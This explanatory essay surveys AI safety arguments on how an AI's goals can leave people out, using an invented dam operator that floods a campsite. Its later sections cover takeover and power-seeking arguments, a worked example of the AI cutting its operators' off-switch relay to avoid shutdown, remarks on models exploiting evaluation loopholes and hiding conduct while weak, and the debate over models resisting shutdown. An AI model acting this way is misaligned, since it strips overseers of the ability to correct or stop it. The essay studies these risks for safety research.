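# Reading an AI's goals from its disregard for people

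## What is being asked, and the background it needs

Researchers who study the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) often try to infer a system's goals from what it did and anything it wrote along the way. Observers disagree about this inference when a system harms people and shows no sign of having considered them. Some see evidence that the system has goals that take no account of people, while others see only a gap in its instructions.

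An invented case illustrates the disagreement. An electricity company puts an AI system in charge of the dams on a river and tells it to produce as much electricity as it can. When demand peaks one summer evening, the system sends a large volume of water through the turbines of the lowest dam. The river below rises within minutes and floods a campsite. Investigators read the logs, which contain reservoir levels, turbine settings, electricity prices and the notes the system wrote while planning. They find no mention of the campsite or of any people.

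One investigator concludes that the system has a goal, producing electricity, that gives no weight to people. Her colleague answers that nobody told it to consider them, and that the company got the electricity it asked for. The logs are consistent with both readings, and with simpler ones. A mechanical float valve that opens a spillway when the reservoir reaches a certain mark could have flooded the same campsite, and its maintenance record wouldn't mention campers either, but nobody would try to work out the valve's goals from that.

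Both investigators agree that the system shows disregard, meaning that its effects on people play no visible part in what it does. "Disregard" describes conduct and leaves the cause open. It is broader than disinterest, which is a visible lack of attention to people, and than indifference, which is a property of a goal.

### Specification, reward, training and goal

A specification is whatever developers or users supply to say what they want. It can be a written instruction, a set of principles, people's feedback on the system's answers, or a formula that scores its performance. A specification failure occurs when the specification leaves out or misstates something the developers or users wanted. The managers of the electricity company never wrote down that they didn't want campers swept away, though they would have said so immediately if asked.

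A reward is a score the system receives for what it does during training. Suppose the developers of the dam system first train it on a computer simulation of the river. At the end of each simulated day, a program adds up the electricity generated, and that total is the reward. The system contains a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which determine how it responds to gauge readings. Over many simulated days, training changes the parameters a little at a time so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely.

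The reward acts on the parameters from outside, and training leaves behind whatever habits of response happened to score well. The procedure doesn't put the scoring formula inside the system as a rule for it to consult. The language models behind current chatbots first learn to predict text, and their developers then adjust them further. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes a growing share of recent improvements to this later "post-training", which includes refining a model for particular tasks. A prompt, the text that a user types in, comes after training and ordinarily changes no parameters. How the system interprets the prompt depends on what training has already done to the system.

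A goal is a stable factor in a system that explains and predicts its choices across many situations. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates this in a draft chapter on AI risk. A friend drives him to the airport in a city he does not know. He cannot predict a single turn, but he can predict where the car will end up, and he could do so just as confidently if the friend lived elsewhere and had to take a different route. Yudkowsky calls such a destination the "target" of the process that steers towards it. A goal in this sense need not involve feelings or consciousness, but it does have to persist when the route changes, which is why the float valve barely qualifies as having one.

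A system can learn a goal that differs from the reward that shaped it, because several goals may earn the same reward in training. The dam system might have learned to generate electricity, to keep water moving through the turbines, or to push up the reading on the company's meter. In the simulation, achieving any one of these goals achieves the others, since moving water always generates power and the meter always records it. Once a turbine loses its connection to the grid or the meter sticks, achieving one goal no longer guarantees achieving the others.

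In his chapter, Yudkowsky retells an old story on this theme, which he warns may be apocryphal. Researchers working for the US Army wanted a neural network, a program with adjustable parameters, to spot camouflaged tanks. They had 200 photographs, half with tanks and half without. They trained the network on 100 of them, and it then sorted the other 100 without an error. In the Pentagon's own tests, it did no better than chance. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Testing it on more photographs from the same batch could not have revealed the fault. His earlier paper, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, extends the worry to an AI's goals. If developers train an AI to make humans smile, it may acquire a goal that could be satisfied by tiling the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

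The gap between what developers supply and what training produces also affects what place people have in a system's goal. Suppose the developers included a heavy penalty for flooding anyone in the reward, but ran the simulation only on winter days, when the campsite was empty. The penalty would never apply, so training would have no way to shape how the system treats campers. This would be a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits the training situations but differs from the one that a correct specification rewarded.

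If an AI's specification leaves something out, that doesn't prove its goal leaves it out too. For example, a company might build its dam operator from a language model trained on a huge amount of human writing, perhaps including dam safety manuals. That system could hold water back to protect campers even though no instruction mentioned them.

An AI can also know which action is right, or what an action would cause, without that knowledge affecting what it does. *Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), describes an imaginary machine that chooses its actions by calculating what yields the most tiny titanium cubes. Such a machine could work out which action is ethically best, and so do very well in a written ethics exam, without its answers affecting its actions. Similarly, the dam system might contain an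 accurate forecast of how deep the water would be at the campsite, but have nothing that links the forecast to its choice of turbine setting.

### The AI that neither hates nor loves

The published version of Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) contains a sentence that later writers on AI risk have often repeated. "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", he wrote, but people are made of atoms that it can use for something else. He was describing an AI far more capable than any that exists, one that could rebuild matter atom by atom across the solar system. Yudkowsky argues that such an AI would not need robot armies or blackmail. Its ordinary operations would kill people unless its choices depended specifically on how those operations affected them.

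The sentence was meant to correct people's tendency to expect a dangerous machine to be malicious. Yudkowsky traces this to anthropomorphism, the habit of assuming human traits in things that are not human. His example is Agent Smith, the artificial intelligence in the film *The Matrix*, who is cool and expressionless at first but later vents his disgust with humanity, with a human facial expression to match.

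Yudkowsky also cites a 1996 experiment in which the psychologists Barrett and Keil gave people stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. When participants answered questions about the stories or retold them, they still treated the computer in strongly humanlike terms, though less so than another group treated God. The experiment dealt with matters such as being in many places at once, so it supports the claim about malice only by analogy, as an example of people picturing a humanlike mind when they have just read about something else.

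Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) state the correction in a section title of *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, "Indifference, Not Malice". They attribute to science fiction the idea of a robot rebellion, in which AIs come to resent their low status as primates might. They find another danger more plausible. Human survival takes scarce resources, and an AI that could harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy might find uses for it that served its goals better than keeping people alive. The dam case applies similar reasoning on a very small scale, with a river in place of the world's energy supply.

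The other half of the sentence, about love, counters the opposite expectation, that a sufficiently intelligent system would turn out kind. In the draft, Yudkowsky compares this hope to that of biologists before the 1960s who expected natural selection to do all sorts of nice things and invented reasons why it would. Some of his critics agree with him on this point. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016), replying to a list of propositions that Yudkowsky had challenged him to deny, agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". In the same list, Yudkowsky restates the older sentence more plainly, saying that an AI does not need to hate anyone in particular to hurt them.

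The argument is conditional, though, as its defenders acknowledge. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs do not care about people at all, and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die "as a side effect". In his post *But why would the AI kill us?* he assumes complete indifference and leaves the case for it to other arguments. Paul Christiano, another researcher, replies that an AI might well care a little.

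Yudkowsky's sentence describes what to expect of a powerful system whose goal has no place for people. The investigators at the campsite must reason in the other direction, from the flood to the goal, if there was one. The sentence gives them a reason not to be reassured by the lack of hostile remarks in the logs. But a float valve makes no hostile remarks either, and knowing that the flood didn't require malice doesn't help them choose among the other explanations.

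### What it did, what it was pursuing, and how it came to pursue that

The dispute between the two investigators runs together three questions that call for different evidence.

The facts about what the system did are the gate positions, flow rates and times, along with the information it received beforehand. Saying that it "ignored the campers", rather than that it released water at a certain hour, suggests that it was aware of the campers, which the gauge readings cannot support.

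Asking what the system was pursuing means asking about its goal, and the answer has to cover more than the evening of the flood. If the goal was electricity, the system should also have made the most of the available water on other days, at other dams and by other means, and it should have behaved differently had the same release generated no power. Neither a single flood nor a finding about what the system was able to do can establish this. Yudkowsky calls the mistake of inferring action from ability, without considering motive, the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. The name comes from an imagined enthusiast who reasons that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of them. The investigators would make a similar mistake if they found that the system had access to the campsite's booking calendar and took this as proof that it had weighed the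 bookings and set them aside. They would know that the system could have taken the campers into account, but not whether anything in it used the calendar.

What the system came to pursue depends on its history: the reward, the simulated days on which it practised, and the instruction the company gave it. Yudkowsky loosely divides failures here into technical and philosophical ones. In a technical failure, the builders misunderstand how their own system works, so it doesn't do what they think it does. This happened if the company protected campers in the reward and still got a system that floods them. In a philosophical failure, the builders set out to build the wrong thing, and success would not have helped anyone. An example is a company that believed only electricity mattered. Yudkowsky notes that the same project can fail in both ways.

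The two readings of the flood answer different questions. "It has a goal in which people do not count" describes what the system was pursuing, while "Nobody told it to count them" concerns how it came to pursue that. Both could be true of the same system, and whether a specification failure is ever a rival explanation to such a goal is a separate dispute. Neither reading settles whether the system realised that the flood went against the company's wishes, and the difference between misalignment and a mistake depends on that.

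### Rewording and its limits

The company wants an answer because it has to decide what to change. The easiest repair is to add a line to the instruction telling the system not to release water while anyone is downstream. If the system was following its instruction closely and the instruction was deficient, the new line may be enough. The managers can then list the other things they had taken for granted, such as anglers, ferries and the town's water supply.

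If training has left the system with a stable tendency to maximise electricity, that goal may survive the rewording, and the system could treat the new line as one more obstacle. It might release the water as soon as the campsite's sensor registers nobody, while a family is still on the path to the car park. Or it might obey the line exactly and next do damage somewhere the line does not cover. Adding more rules would leave the tendency in place, so a lasting repair would mean retraining or replacing the system. That costs much more, and the company would waste the money if a clearer sentence could have solved the problem.

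The company also can't just test the new wording to find out whether it works. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for AI models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. So a week of good behaviour under observation is weaker evidence that the repair worked than it would be for a pump or a valve.

The diagnosis also determines where to look for the next accident. If the fault lay in the instruction, every dam operating under the same instruction is at risk, whichever AI system runs it. If the fault lies in a goal that this system acquired in training, every dam run by a copy of the system is at risk, even if its instruction is better and nothing has gone wrong there yet.

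## Being indifferent to people and paying them no attention

To say that a system's goal has no place for people is to say something about how the system ranks outcomes. Decision theorists represent such a ranking with a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that meet the goal better. Let *h* stand for everything about people in an outcome, such as how many are alive, whether they are hurt and what they want. Let *x* stand for everything else, such as how much electricity the dam has produced. The system is indifferent to people if

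U(h, x) = U(h′, x) for every h, h′ and x.

An indifferent system gives two outcomes the same score if they differ only in what happens to people. If the dam produces 500 megawatt-hours tonight, the system scores that outcome the same whether the campers are asleep or drowned.

In practice, facts about people seldom change alone. A flooded campsite brings police, an inquiry and perhaps an engineer who turns the system off, and a system that is off produces no electricity. When the system compares possible actions, it has to average over what might follow from each action *a*:

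EU(a) = Σ P(h, x | a) · U(x)

An indifferent system's utility function leaves people out, but the probabilities it assigns to what will happen still take them into account. The system can therefore have strong reasons to pay attention to people.

Disinterest, by contrast, is a visible lack of attention, so it is a matter of conduct. Either can occur without the other. A burglar who watches a house for a week pays close attention to when the family goes out, but may not care at all what happens to them. Conversely, the dam system might log flow rates and nothing about campers, yet still protect them because training that penalised floods gave it a habit of never letting the flow exceed a certain rate.

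Hostility is a different property of the goal from indifference. A hostile system's utility falls when people do better and everything else stays the same, so it would give up some electricity to flood the campsite. An indifferent system wouldn't give up any electricity to flood the campsite or to spare it.

A system might also leave people alone out of respect. This can look like indifference, since the system neither asks the campers about their plans nor tries to improve their holiday. But its choices depend on whether they would interfere with the campers, and it would lose electricity rather than wash away their tents. It also has to know whether anyone is there, so respect can require more information about people than indifference does.

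### Reasons to learn about people and reasons to influence them

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use a diagram of causes and effects to work out when an agent can gain by knowing or changing something. The diagram has a node for the agent's decision, at least one for its utility, and others for facts about the world. An arrow means one thing directly affects another. An arrow into the decision means the agent observes that fact before it acts.

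A fact has value of information if the agent could achieve a higher expected utility by observing it before deciding. The definition covers only facts that the decision can't affect, since nobody can observe the result of a decision before making it. Sometimes the diagram alone shows that a fact has no value of information, because the fact has no remaining connection to the utility once the decision and the agent's other observations are held constant.

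An instrumental control incentive concerns influence. Suppose the agent makes its best decision, but one variable X takes the value it would have had under some other decision *d*, while the rest of the world responds to the decision the agent really made. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U],

where both averages take into account what the agent has observed. Such an incentive is possible only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of the field, explains it more loosely as asking what the agent is both interested in and able to control. A side effect, which does not lead on to the utility, creates no such incentive, even if every optimal policy has that effect.

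Everitt and colleagues describe a program that recommends posts and is scored on clicks. Posts change users' opinions, and opinions affect what users click, so the program has an incentive to change opinions. It might stir up strong emotions because emotional users are easier to predict. They propose scoring the program on predicted clicks instead, using a separate model of what users would click if their opinions had not changed. Posts might still change opinions, but this would no longer raise the program's score. Neither version of the score gives any weight to users' opinions for their own sake.

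A system can also respond to people without observing them. In another of their examples, a university's program predicts applicants' grades from the secondary school they attended. Race affects which school an applicant went to, so the best predictions vary with race, although the program isn't given applicants' race and wouldn't predict any better if it were. Similarly, the dam system reduces its output when the town goes to bed, because the price of electricity falls then.

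Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing the causal relationships and does not measure how strong an incentive is. A diagram shows which incentives are possible. The definitions describe optimal policies, but a trained system may miss an opportunity that an optimal one would take.

### The dam with and without an off switch

Suppose the dam system's utility is the electricity it produces this season and nothing else. Running the turbines at full flow this evening would add 100 MWh. There is a 30 per cent chance that someone is camping below. The operators can switch the system off remotely. If the water floods an occupied campsite, there is an even chance that they will do so for the rest of the season, at a cost of 10,000 MWh. (All these figures are invented.)

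If the system can't find out whether anyone is camping, releasing the water gains 100 MWh but loses 1,500 MWh on average (0.3 × 0.5 × 10,000), so it does better to hold the water back. If it has the campsite's booking calendar, it can release the water only when the campsite is empty, for an expected gain of 70 MWh. The calendar is therefore worth 70 MWh to the system, even though it gives campers no weight at all. Anyone reading its logs would see it check for campers before every release, and might well think it considerate.

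The system also has an incentive to influence anything that links the release to the loss of electricity, including the campers, the operators and their switch. Suppose the switch works through a relay that the system can disconnect using 5 MWh. It could then release the water whether or not anyone was there and gain 95 MWh, more than the 70 MWh it gets by sparing the campers. The calendar would still be worth 3.5 MWh, because the system could leave the relay alone when the campsite was empty. The system would therefore keep checking the bookings, even though it would also release the water when campers were there.

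Now suppose that nobody can switch the system off, and that floods have no other effect on its output. The release gains 100 MWh whether or not anyone is camping, so the system has no reason to open the calendar, and drowning the campers is a side effect of the release.

The system has the same utility function, and is equally indifferent to people, whether it studies the bookings or ignores them. So indifference alone doesn't predict inattention. Indifference predicts inattention only when people can't affect what the system is trying to achieve, or when the system fails to recognise that they can.

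### Soares's argument about a powerful AI

Soares applies similar reasoning to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. The argument of *But why would the AI kill us?* relies on five premises:

1. The AI is completely indifferent to people and to other sentient life.
2. It can achieve its goals better with more resources.
3. People's bodies and the living world around them contain more usable energy than the AI would spend collecting it.
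4. People could interfere with the AI, in particular by building a second superintelligence.
5. The AI could get more from the material people are made of than from trading with them.

It follows that the AI has reasons to kill people, and its goal gives it no reason to hold back.

Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning the living things in a square metre yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight from the same area. The Sun holds vastly more energy, but Soares argues that this wouldn't necessarily lead an AI to ignore the Earth, because it could use both sources. If it enclosed the Sun to collect its output, the Earth would freeze even if the AI otherwise left it alone.

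On interference, Soares argues that removing people would probably be easier than building everything to withstand whatever rival they produced next. Permanent surveillance would also be harder than removing them, since people would try to evade it. On trade, he points to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car. Many of the horses that remain are here because some people like them. An AI that liked having people around would spare them, but he thinks nobody yet knows how to build one.

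These premises imply different amounts of attention to people, though an AI could be completely indifferent to people in every case. An AI that took the Sun's energy could kill everyone as a side effect, without any reason to consider them. An AI that used people's bodies as fuel would need to know where they were, but not what they thought. An AI that feared a rival would have to find out what people were planning and what they could build.

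### Whether an AI would be completely indifferent

Christiano's reply focuses on how little an AI would gain by killing people. We can write the AI's utility as G + *w*H, where G is the share of the available resources it ends up with, H is 1 if people survive and 0 if they don't, and *w* is the weight it gives to their survival, which is zero if it is completely indifferent. If sparing people reduces G by *c*, the AI spares them whenever *w* is greater than *c*.

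Christiano guesses that *c* lies between one in a billion and one in a trillion. He estimates that keeping the Earth habitable might delay the AI's expansion by about a month, and the energy in the living world is negligible by comparison. A very powerful AI could also protect itself from human interference with a tiny fraction of its resources. On these figures, a weight of one in a hundred million would be enough to save everyone.

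He sees many ways an AI could come to care that much. One trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend far more than that on preserving the environment, respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist and treating fictional characters well. He expects few minds to have simple, coherent preferences, because preferences form messily. He points out that the argument also works against people, because a slight preference for getting rid of them would outweigh the gain in resources just as easily.

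Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50 per cent. He thinks conflict is a more likely cause than pure indifference, because an AI at war with a rival of similar strength might not be able to risk even a few days' delay. A weak AI might also kill people because it had no safer way to stop them interfering.

Soares had assumed complete indifference and admits that he hasn't thought much about this. He finds it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling people. But he expects it to replace them with a version it liked better, much as people who set out to preserve nature might redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered. The post also claims that making an AI care even a tiny bit, once it is extremely capable and has reflected on its goals, is almost as hard as solving all of alignment, the problem of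 making an AI's goals fit what people want. In another exchange with Christiano, Soares moved somewhat towards the view that an AI might alter existing people rather than kill them.

Neither of them has measurements that could settle this, and Christiano's estimates of what an AI would lose are guesses about technology that nobody has built. His inequality is still useful on a smaller scale. If the dam would have lost half a season's output by holding back the water, the flood is little evidence of how much weight the system gives to campers. If it would have lost only a minute's output, and the system knew the campers were there, that weight must be close to zero or negative.

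The philosopher David Thorstad questions the assumption of indifference on different grounds. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he accepts that AI systems will often have somewhat undesirable goals. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would already count as misaligned in the loose sense that many writers use. But he thinks nobody has shown that the misalignment will be bad enough for an AI to accept the loss of human control over the future.

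Thorstad tests this on an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours to run more trials. When he gave the case to the language model GPT-4o, it refused, saying that the purpose was to save lives. This shows that the model could recognise what the order left out, but it is weak evidence about what the model would do with real power, just as a good mark in a written ethics exam is weak evidence about what the titanium-cube machine would do. Thorstad's point about the burden of proof doesn't depend on the test, because complete indifference is a strong assumption that needs its own argument.

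### Whether most goals lead to seeking power over people

The premises about resources and interference are instances of instrumental convergence, a thesis that the philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to develop. It holds that things such as survival and resources would help an agent achieve almost any goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow disputes the inference that an AI will seek resources because they would help it achieve its goals. He writes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his own ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. Likewise, an AI whose only goal was to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop and gather resources on the way.

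To test the thesis, Gallow imagines a perfectly rational agent called Sia, whose desires he draws at random from all possible desires. Between any two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more, she is biased towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires (at least in many simple decisions), and towards options that allow more choices later. Suppose a game offers a different prize each day and ends when Sia takes one. She will probably wait on the first day, because the first prize is unlikely to be better than all the later ones.

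These biases don't amount to a tendency to eliminate people. In another game, Sia can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. The bias towards later choices makes her more likely to pull the trigger. Gallow adds that a world without people might offer fewer choices, because other agents tend to force decisions. Even when a bias favours harming people, it only makes harm more likely than some alternatives, and doesn't make it likely overall.

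Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. That would weaken the argument that an AI must prevent people from retraining it. Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's reasoning also needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, such as making success more probable.

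Thorstad divides the thesis into three claims, each stronger than the last. The first is that power would help many agents achieve their goals, the second is that many agents will pursue power, and the third is that they will pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the related objection that these arguments tend to rest on the assumption of one overriding goal, whereas evolved agents such as humans have no single utility function.

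Alexander Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to put part of the case on a mathematical footing. As Thorstad presents their work, they define the power of a situation *s* as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward for being in that situation now, and V*(s) is the largest total reward the agent can collect from there. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. Power is roughly how well an agent could expect to do from a situation if nobody knew its goal.

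"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that one situation gives an agent at least as much power as another, under most ways of reassigning rewards to outcomes, if it offers a copy of all the other's futures. In the paper's example, an agent can enter one of two rooms or shut down. Each room leads to several possible futures and shutdown leads to only one, so most assignments of rewards favour a room. The paper conjectures that agents planning far ahead will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

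Thorstad replies that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. He also proposes a variant in which shutdown leads to "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same theorem, most reward functions favour Dreamland. Either developers could make an AI safe by offering it Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would see that all those states are much the same as being off. In the second case, counting futures doesn't show much about shutdown either. Finally, he objects that an agent acts on the rewards it has, so what it would do if someone shuffled them reveals little about its behaviour.

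*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) partly defends the thesis. It calls a ranking of situations "strictly" convergent if an agent with random goals, choosing between two options, is more likely than not to take the one that leads to the higher-ranked situation. The paper finds some truth in the claim that power is convergent in this sense, but warns that the claim may predict little, because it isn't always possible to tell which option brings more power without knowing the agent's goal. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

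These criticisms count against predictions about AIs whose goals are unknown, but they have less force when we know an AI's goal and situation. We don't need a theorem about random desires to see that a system maximising electricity output benefits from keeping its turbines running, or that operators who can switch it off are an obstacle. Whether it would seize other dams depends on what it would have to give up to do so and what else it values, as Gallow and Thorstad argue.

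### Interest without care

If an indifferent system can take an interest in people, enough interest might protect them. Elon Musk made this argument in 2023, when he was founding the AI company xAI. He said that an AI that tried to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, because people are an interesting part of the universe.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied the same year that being interesting to scientists has not helped laboratory rats much. An AI that was curious about people might learn more by dissecting some of them and running simulations than by leaving human society intact. It might also learn what it wanted to know and move on to something else.

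In Everitt and colleagues' terms, facts about people would have value of information for Musk's AI. That gives it a reason to observe people, and it can easily come with an incentive to interfere with them. If the dam system were scored on predicting how people behave in floods, it would watch the campsite closely and would eventually have a reason to flood it.

Musk's conclusion would hold if the AI had a permanent interest specifically in people living freely and in large numbers. But then its utility would depend on how people lived, so it would no longer be indifferent to them. Developers would have to build that dependence into its goal, which is much the same task as making it care about people.

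### What each attitude predicts

Here, a system is weak if people can switch it off or retrain it and it relies on things they control, and strong if neither is true. The predictions are for systems that understand their situation and plan ahead.

| Attitude to people | When the system is weak | When the system is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Complete indifference | Pays attention to people who can stop it or supply it, and treats them well while that pays, or conceals what it is doing. Disregards everyone else. | Disregards people unless they have something it can use. Harms them as a side effect, and spares them only if that costs nothing. |
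| Slight care | Behaves much like an indifferent system, but avoids harm where the cost is tiny. | Keeps people alive if that takes a small enough share of its resources, though it may change them to suit itself. |
| Strong care | Finds out what people need and gives up part of its other aims to provide it. | Goes on doing so when nobody can make it. |
| Respect | Learns enough to avoid interfering, and otherwise leaves people alone. | Does the same, and leaves them the resources they live on. |
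| Hostility | May behave well while people could retaliate, and accepts some cost to harm them when they couldn't. | Seeks people out to harm them, even when it gains nothing else. |
| Interest without care | Watches people and asks about them, and experiments on them where it can. | Keeps as many people as it can learn from, in whatever conditions teach it most. |

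## How an objective that leaves people out leads to their being disregarded

An objective that leaves people out gives a system no reason to harm them. The system harms them only if it uses up or changes something their safety depends on while pursuing that objective.

### Variables that nobody mentioned

When a system can affect *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", as Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). People may care a great deal about one of those variables. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

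A system can push the variables its objective leaves out to extreme values without preferring those values, because changing them lets it improve the variables the objective includes. The flow past the campsite is one of the variables left out. Keeping it low limits how much electricity the dam can produce, so a system that maximises electricity lets the flow rise as far as the turbines allow.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room. A vase stands in its path, and the robot will probably knock it over. They write that an objective covering only one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment", so a system optimising it might cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase,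 but the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and listing every possible disruption may not be feasible. Amodei and colleagues also expect side effects to be bad on average, because the existing state of the world may already reflect what people want.

The word "often" matters in Russell's claim. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, replies that the claim isn't obviously true. If the system maximises the variables in its objective, it will probably drive them to values that would never occur naturally, at the expense of other things. If it only has to bring them to ordinary values, the rest of the world may change little.

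### Ten units of effort

A small calculation shows the mechanism and its limits. Suppose the dam's operators have ten units of effort to divide between producing electricity, *e*, and keeping people downstream safe, *s*, so that *e* + *s* = 10. People want to maximise √(*e* × *s*), which is high only if they get a reasonable amount of both. The optimiser maximises *e* alone, starting from a cautious split of two units on electricity and eight on safety.

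| Electricity (*e*), which is also the optimiser's score | Safety (*s*) | Worth to people, √(*e* × *s*) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Each unit the optimiser moves from safety to electricity raises its score by one. Safety doesn't appear in the score, so the optimiser keeps moving units until none are left. It ends at *e* = 10 and *s* = 0, which is worth nothing to people, while an even split would have been worth 5.

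The managers would have been pleased with the first three units, since people's position improved. The last unit does the most damage, raising the score from 9 to 10 while reducing the worth to people from 3 to 0. A company that judged the system by its early results would have no warning.

The outcome depends on electricity and safety drawing on the same ten units. If safety had its own budget that the optimiser couldn't touch, *e* would still go to its maximum and nobody would be hurt. The outcome also depends on the score rising with every extra unit of electricity. If the town could use only five units and the score stopped rising there, the optimiser would have no reason to take a sixth, but it would also have no reason to spend the other five on safety.

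The company could add a rule that *s* must be at least 2. The optimiser would then choose *e* = 8, which is worth 4 to people, nearly as good as the best split. But suppose people also care about the safety of anglers at another spot on the river, *a*, and the value to them is the cube root of *e* × *s* × *a*. The rule protects only the campers, so the optimiser disregards the anglers as it did the campers before, choosing *e* = 8, *s* = 2 and *a* = 0. The result is again worth nothing, whereas an even split would have been worth about 3.3.

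### When leaving something out must end badly

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. They describe the state of the world as a list of *L* attributes, *z* = (*z*₁, …, *z*_L), and assume the following:

1. People's utility U(*z*) is continuous and rises with every attribute.
2. The attributes compete. A state is possible only if C(*z*) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and also rises with every attribute, and each attribute *z*ᵢ has a lowest possible value, *b*ᵢ.
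3. The robot's objective is continuous, rises with every attribute it mentions, and mentions only *J* of them, where *J* < *L*.
4. The robot keeps this objective for ever and eventually pushes it as high as it can go.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the room this freed to raise an attribute in its objective, and get a higher score, so the world wouldn't yet have settled.

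That accounts for *s* = 0 in the table, but it doesn't show that people end up worse off than they began, since the gains in the other attributes might be worth it. The second theorem gives the condition under which they aren't. It says that these two statements are equivalent:

- For every level of utility *u*, the set of possible states with U(*z*) ≥ *u* is compact (closed and bounded).
- For every *u*, every objective of the kind described, and every unmentioned attribute *k*, there is a threshold B such that, if *b*ₖ < B, the optimisation eventually brings people's utility down to *u* or lower.

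If the robot's score goes up and down on the way to its limit, people's utility may recover in between. Because *u* can be arbitrarily low, the loss has no bound, provided the neglected attribute can fall far enough. Compactness means, loosely, that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under some further conditions, compactness holds when each additional unit of an attribute benefits people less and less relative to the resources it uses. The result doesn't depend on how the robot optimises or which attributes the designer chose to mention.

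Their example is a system that recommends posts. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they put only the first two into the objective because those are easier to measure. The total value to the designers rises at first, levels off and then falls. In the calculations, the system eventually did harm no matter which two of the four attributes the objective included.

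Real systems may violate several of the assumptions. No real system optimises forever, and one that stopped at *e* = 8 in the table would leave people no worse off than when they began. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) therefore places the theorem among work on limiting how hard a system optimises. The things people care about also don't always compete. If releasing water gradually protected both the turbines and the campers, even a system with no concern for campers would protect them.

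The model also assumes that the robot's only connection to what people want is its objective. That describes a language model poorly, because training supplies much of that connection. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces some of the written principles for Claude, Anthropic's language model, including a comparison of Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect other people. A prompt that doesn't mention third parties is therefore only part of such a model's specification. The theorem would apply to the whole specification, and only to the extent that training had made the model a maximiser of anything.

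### Holding the rest of the world still, or changing the objective

One remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine is to have the robot keep every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. Any gain in a suitably chosen objective would then be a real gain for people. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that it is hard to make a robot preserve a large and unknown set of things. Amodei and colleagues had already pointed out that a robot penalised for any change from the world's initial state would resist changes made by other people and by nature. Penalising differences from what would have happened had the robot done nothing avoids that problem, but doing nothing isn't always safe, for example when a robot is carrying a heavy box or a system is controlling a dam during a storm.

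The other remedy is to revise the objective as the world changes. In the table, the company would ask for more electricity until *e* reached 5 and then ask for something else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people gain from this if the robot doesn't waste resources, people step in before the world has changed much, and the objective at each stage covers the attributes that matter most to them relative to the resources those attributes use. If the robot may waste resources, only turning it off immediately guarantees no loss. The remedy also fails if the robot can stop people from changing its objective, and this possibility motivates the dispute over models that resist shutdown.

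### When the specification does mention people

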